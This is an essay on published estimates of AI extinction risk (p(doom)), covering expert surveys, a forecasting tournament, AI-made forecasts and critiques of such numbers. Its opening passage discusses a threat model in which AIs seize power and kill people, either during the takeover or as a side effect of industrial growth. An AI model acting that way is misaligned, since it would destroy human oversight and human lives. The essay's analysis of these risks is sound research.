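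Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction depends mostly on whether the AIs would care about people at all. If they didn't, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a side effect of rapid industrial growth that might, for example, boil the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a very slight wish to spare people could therefore be enough, and he thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight wish to do so. It might come from their training or from trade with others who value human survival. Because the wish might not be strong enough, or the AIs might never act on it, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He adds roughly 10 percentage points for killing during the takeover and for AIs that actively want people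 dead.

One reader of the post accepted the reasoning but gave only a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little. If everyone dies in all the other cases, the chance of extinction after a takeover is at least 85%. Shlegeris's 35% for takeover then implies about 30% for extinction instead of 9%, with no change to the date of human-level AI or the chance of takeover. Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements of this kind should usually make little difference to what people do, since a takeover would be a disaster even if nobody died. But they matter a lot when comparing Shlegeris's 35% with Hubinger's 10%, because on Greenblatt's figures Shlegeris gives extinction a slightly lower probability than Hubinger does.

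## What the published risk estimates measure, and how far to trust them

Two estimates that look far apart can nearly agree, as Shlegeris's 35% for a takeover and Hubinger's 10% for extinction do. The same figure can also describe very different levels of danger. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as seeing at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. The quoted figure has no time frame, so it doesn't show whether Nanda is more or less worried than Hubinger, whose 10% covers only ten years.

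Readers can compare two estimates only if they know the outcome and period each one covers and what each forecaster assumed. Surveys make this easier because many people answer the same question, but the results depend on who responds and how seriously they take the question.

### The researcher survey's extinction questions

Grace and colleagues, whose 2023 survey produced the 2047 date for machines that beat people at every task, also asked how badly things could go. All respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", on the assumption that such machines will exist at some point. Each respondent also got one of three further questions, chosen at random:

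| Outcome in the question | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad in the long run, assuming the machines exist | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

Random assignment makes the last three rows a small experiment on wording. Adding a limit of 100 years lowered the share who gave at least 10% by six percentage points. Naming loss of control as the cause raised it by four points, which it logically should not have done, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. With samples of this size, the four points could be chance. The median doubled only because respondents favor round numbers. It is 5% if 47% of them answer 10% or more, and 10% if 51% do. Headline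 figures of 5% and 10% therefore come from almost the same set of answers.

None of the questions separates extinction from other disasters of similar size. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, acknowledges in its *FAQ* that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind, since some of them wrote about other risks. The median researcher's estimate of the chance that everyone dies is probably below 5%.

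Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. On another question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers seem to hold this view while also giving AI a 5% chance of ending in disaster.

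Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their date for human-level machines 13 years earlier, but their average estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The share giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If researchers thought an early arrival was much more dangerous, these figures should have risen. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 is unlikely to explain the drop. Either something else that year reassured them, or most of them don't consider the date when they estimate the risk.

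### Objections to the survey and AI Impacts' reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

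This objection applies only to the first row of the table. The other three questions do not include the assumption, and the answers to them were at least as high. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. This objection is harder to answer, because nobody could do such an analysis in the 15 minutes the survey takes.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. This is a fair criticism of the survey as risk analysis, but it doesn't show that vagueness raised the estimates. The one version of the question that named a cause, though only in broad terms, got the highest estimates.

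Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She suspects that other busy people did too and that those who answered were more junior as a result. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the answers. Mitchell also pointed out that they invited nobody from the main conferences on AI ethics. We can't tell from the results how those researchers would have answered.

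AI Impacts has replied to the suspicion that people worried about extinction were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, and 95% of those who began reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The most convincing evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also gave a median estimate of 5%.

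That is a good answer to the claim that a few activists produced the result, but it is weaker evidence about the 85% who never replied. Among respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. For that view to be held by half of everyone invited, about 49% of non-respondents would have to hold it too (0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% ≈ 50%). If non-respondents were ten percentage points less likely than respondents to hold it, which is easy to imagine, the median for everyone invited would be under 5%. Even if only a quarter of non-respondents held it, 30% of everyone invited would, which is still a sizeable minority.

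### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online, more than three-quarters of them at universities or research organisations (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand.

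Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4% of answers, a smaller share than hype. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention that extinction gets.

The 3.4% is a narrow count. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment add up to 12% of the answers. The true share could be lower, because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Even at 12%, these worries came up about half as often as malicious, mistaken or excessive use of AI, which nearly 25% of the answers mentioned.

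The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. A question about the greatest worry combines how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come. But the results are still somewhat hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, and someone who firmly believed the 5% and weighed risks by expected deaths would hardly name misinformation first. Some researchers may not weigh risks this way. For many others, 5% is probably a number they write down when asked and rarely think about afterwards.

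Among the London respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Few people in either group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, but those who agreed were more likely to do so (around 5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed).

O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, think that AI Impacts hides the diversity of experts' views by asking them for probabilities. AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%. The London team reports 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4% counts only the responses the team analysed. By either count, more than 90% of the people invited did not respond, so the London survey is even more exposed to selection bias than the AI Impacts survey.

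Surveys also ask researchers about the pace of AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, reported that November, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% told Grace and colleagues that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted after the incidents and rapid advances of 2026, but supporting a slowdown is different from feeling optimistic about one, and the results depend heavily on which researchers a survey reaches.

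Readers also can't infer a risk estimate from a researcher's preference about slowing AI development. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% might think that is enough to justify slowing down, while another who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to get more considered answers. From June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters answered dozens of forecasting questions and wrote out their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that participants could earn money by persuading others, and that the organisers also tested bonuses for predicting what others would say.

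Grace and colleagues give the median answers for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The participants were 88 superforecasters, 59 experts in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 experts in existential risk generally. The AI experts' median is eight times the superforecasters', but there were so few AI experts that the two intervals overlap. The gap between the superforecasters and the general existential risk experts is more reliable.

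All of these figures are for the same outcome and end date, so the differences between them are real disagreements. Comparing them with Hubinger's figure requires adjusting for time, because his minimum of 10% is for ten years and the superforecasters' 0.38% is for 78. Spread evenly, 0.38% comes to about 0.05% for any ten years, which makes Hubinger's minimum about 200 times as high, compared with 26 times before the adjustment. The superforecasters presumably expected more of the danger later on, which would make the gap for the next ten years even larger. They also gave their answers before ChatGPT came out, and some of them would probably give higher figures now.

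Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since the nuclear and biological experts also gave much higher figures than the superforecasters. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A person's p(doom) therefore partly reflects how fragile they think the world is in general.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some blamed the format in comments on the announcement. They argued in written threads, often waited a week or more for a reply and hardly knew their teammates, most of whom appeared only as usernames. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

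A better format might have helped a little, but the institute's later project, in which a smaller group of sceptics and concerned people argued for eight weeks, also barely narrowed the gap. Outside such projects, the discussion is often worse. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that online debate is becoming tribal, with each camp calling the other names.

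The tournament's organisers found one possible sign of who was right. The people who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They evidently understood the people they disagreed with, which counts in their favour, but it's unclear whether being good at predicting colleagues' opinions makes someone good at predicting what AI will do.

### Forecasts made by AI

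*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of several sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The project's team includes Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting accuracy.

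They give the largest disaster, which would kill roughly a billion people, a chance of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The AI figures are in the same range as those of the human experts on the LEAP panel, who gave 1% by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

This agreement is weak confirmation, because AI models learn from human writing, including many human forecasts, and may simply be reproducing the opinions of people like the panellists. The models' good record on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to this one. The project is useful mainly because AI can update thousands of forecasts at little cost, and because some of the forecasts about smaller disasters can be checked within a few years.

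### A probability with nothing to check it against

People who estimate the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence have no past cases or tested theory to draw on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from a theory that predicts orbits very accurately. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems built ever better successors, the process that worries most people with high estimates.

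A p(doom) is therefore a degree of belief. It describes how strongly someone expects an outcome, given their evidence and how they weigh it. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can rest on past frequencies, a well-tested theory or personal judgement, and they think these estimates rest only on judgement. They argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on that basis, and should prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

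Superforecasters show that judgement can be good without a theory behind it, but they learned by making many forecasts, seeing how each came out and adjusting. A forecast of extinction gives almost no feedback. If it comes true, nobody is left to learn from it, and if it doesn't, survival can do little to show which forecaster was right. Suppose one person puts the risk over ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and an onlooker thinks they are equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive ten years later, the onlooker should lower the first person's chance of being right only from 50% to 47%, because survival was likely on either view.

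People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. During the tournament, the institute ran a separate survey of the public. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

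If researchers are as easy to sway as the experiment's participants, their 5% means very little. AI Impacts doubts that they are. Somebody whose real guess is one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. Respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. The experiment also changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so we can't tell which change affected the estimates. Repeating it with experts and superforecasters would be easy, and would probably help us judge how far to trust p(doom) estimates more than another survey would.

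Harford criticizes what people use the numbers for. He writes that some forecasts are small talk and some are attempts to get attention, which in this case comes at the expense of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Even an accurate forecast can leave out what its users need to know. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast may have been right, but the company needed to know about laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the exact probability of an AI catastrophe would still not know whether to guard against a laboratory accident, a coup or a plague.

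### Why state a number at all

When people don't give numbers, they can disagree enormously without noticing. The median superforecaster, at 0.38%, and Nanda, at 10% or more, could both truthfully say that AI might wipe out humanity. Harford accepts this point about forecasts in general. He credits Tetlock with realising that experts who predict that a country "may soon" face a crisis can never be wrong, and that forecasts therefore need an exact outcome and a deadline.

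Numerical estimates also help to check claims such as Harford's that AI distracts people from greater dangers. In the tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered diseases. Even this sceptical group thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. This suggests that concern about AI isn't merely a product of AI companies' publicity. It doesn't settle how to divide attention between the risks, because a nuclear war could kill a great many people without killing everyone.

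Forecasts of smaller harms provide some of the missing feedback. If forecasters give a 20% chance that AI will cause a disaster with a thousand deaths within a few years, and answer many similar questions, their record will show whether they tend to exaggerate. Extrapolating from these forecasts to the largest disasters is difficult, though. A disaster that kills 800 million people is nearly six tenfold increases above one that kills a thousand. If each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, the 20% implies a 0.33% chance of the largest disaster, and if each cuts it to a third, the chance is 0.03%. An AI takeover might not follow any such pattern, because it could happen without smaller versions first. A good record on smaller disasters would therefore be a reason to trust a forecaster's general judgement, but only a weak reason to trust their p(doom).

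The best argument for stating numbers is that decisions depend on them even when nobody writes them down. AI Impacts points out that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already relying on a guess about the harm. Conitzer doubts the available frameworks, but a developer can't wait for a better theory if a rival won't. He goes on to analyse how a developer should choose whether to start the process of self-improvement when a rival faces the same choice.

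The uncertainty matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a safeguard would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 0.38%, the safeguard saves about 3 million lives on average (0.0038 × 0.1 × 8 billion), and if the risk is 10%, it saves 80 million. A cheap safeguard is worth having at either risk, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments can do a good deal without settling the number. A pause of several years would cost far more, and somebody could reasonably support it at 10% and oppose it at 0.38%. Anyone making a decision like that relies on a guess about the risk, even if they refuse to give a number.

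The existing figures are precise enough to refute both the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the risk of extinction seriously and the claim that the field expects extinction. A tenfold difference between two groups that answered the same question probably reflects a real difference in belief, but the difference between 3% and 5% almost certainly doesn't matter.

### Biases in both directions

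Critics usually assume that who takes part makes the estimates too high, and sometimes it does. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. The experts also had to give up months of spare time to debate catastrophic risks, so they were unlikely to be typical of their fields.

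Some of the selection in the researcher survey probably lowered the risk estimates slightly, because people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond than others, and those who did respond gave higher risks. Women were also less likely to respond, but they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. Superforecasters were selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, where predicting little change is usually right. A habit of predicting little change could lead them to underestimate a danger with no precedent.

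Funding can also introduce bias as well as reduce it. AI Impacts has received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, some of which have campaigned about existential risk. It replies that such surveys are easy to fund, so it has little reason to please any particular funder, and that it paid respondents with much of the money in order to reduce bias. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but funders who worry about extinction could still have a subtler effect by paying for many surveys about it and few about anything else.

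Talk of extinction may work as advertising for AI companies, but they also have a reason to downplay the danger, because fear leads to regulation and slower sales. In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' request for tools to slow their own industry. Signing could still be self-interested, because a slowdown would protect the companies already in front, but it would also threaten the growth on which their employees' shares depend.

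If companies' interests strongly affected what researchers believe about extinction, those in industry should answer questions about it differently from those at universities. Karanam found that about 3% of each group named existential risk as their greatest worry.
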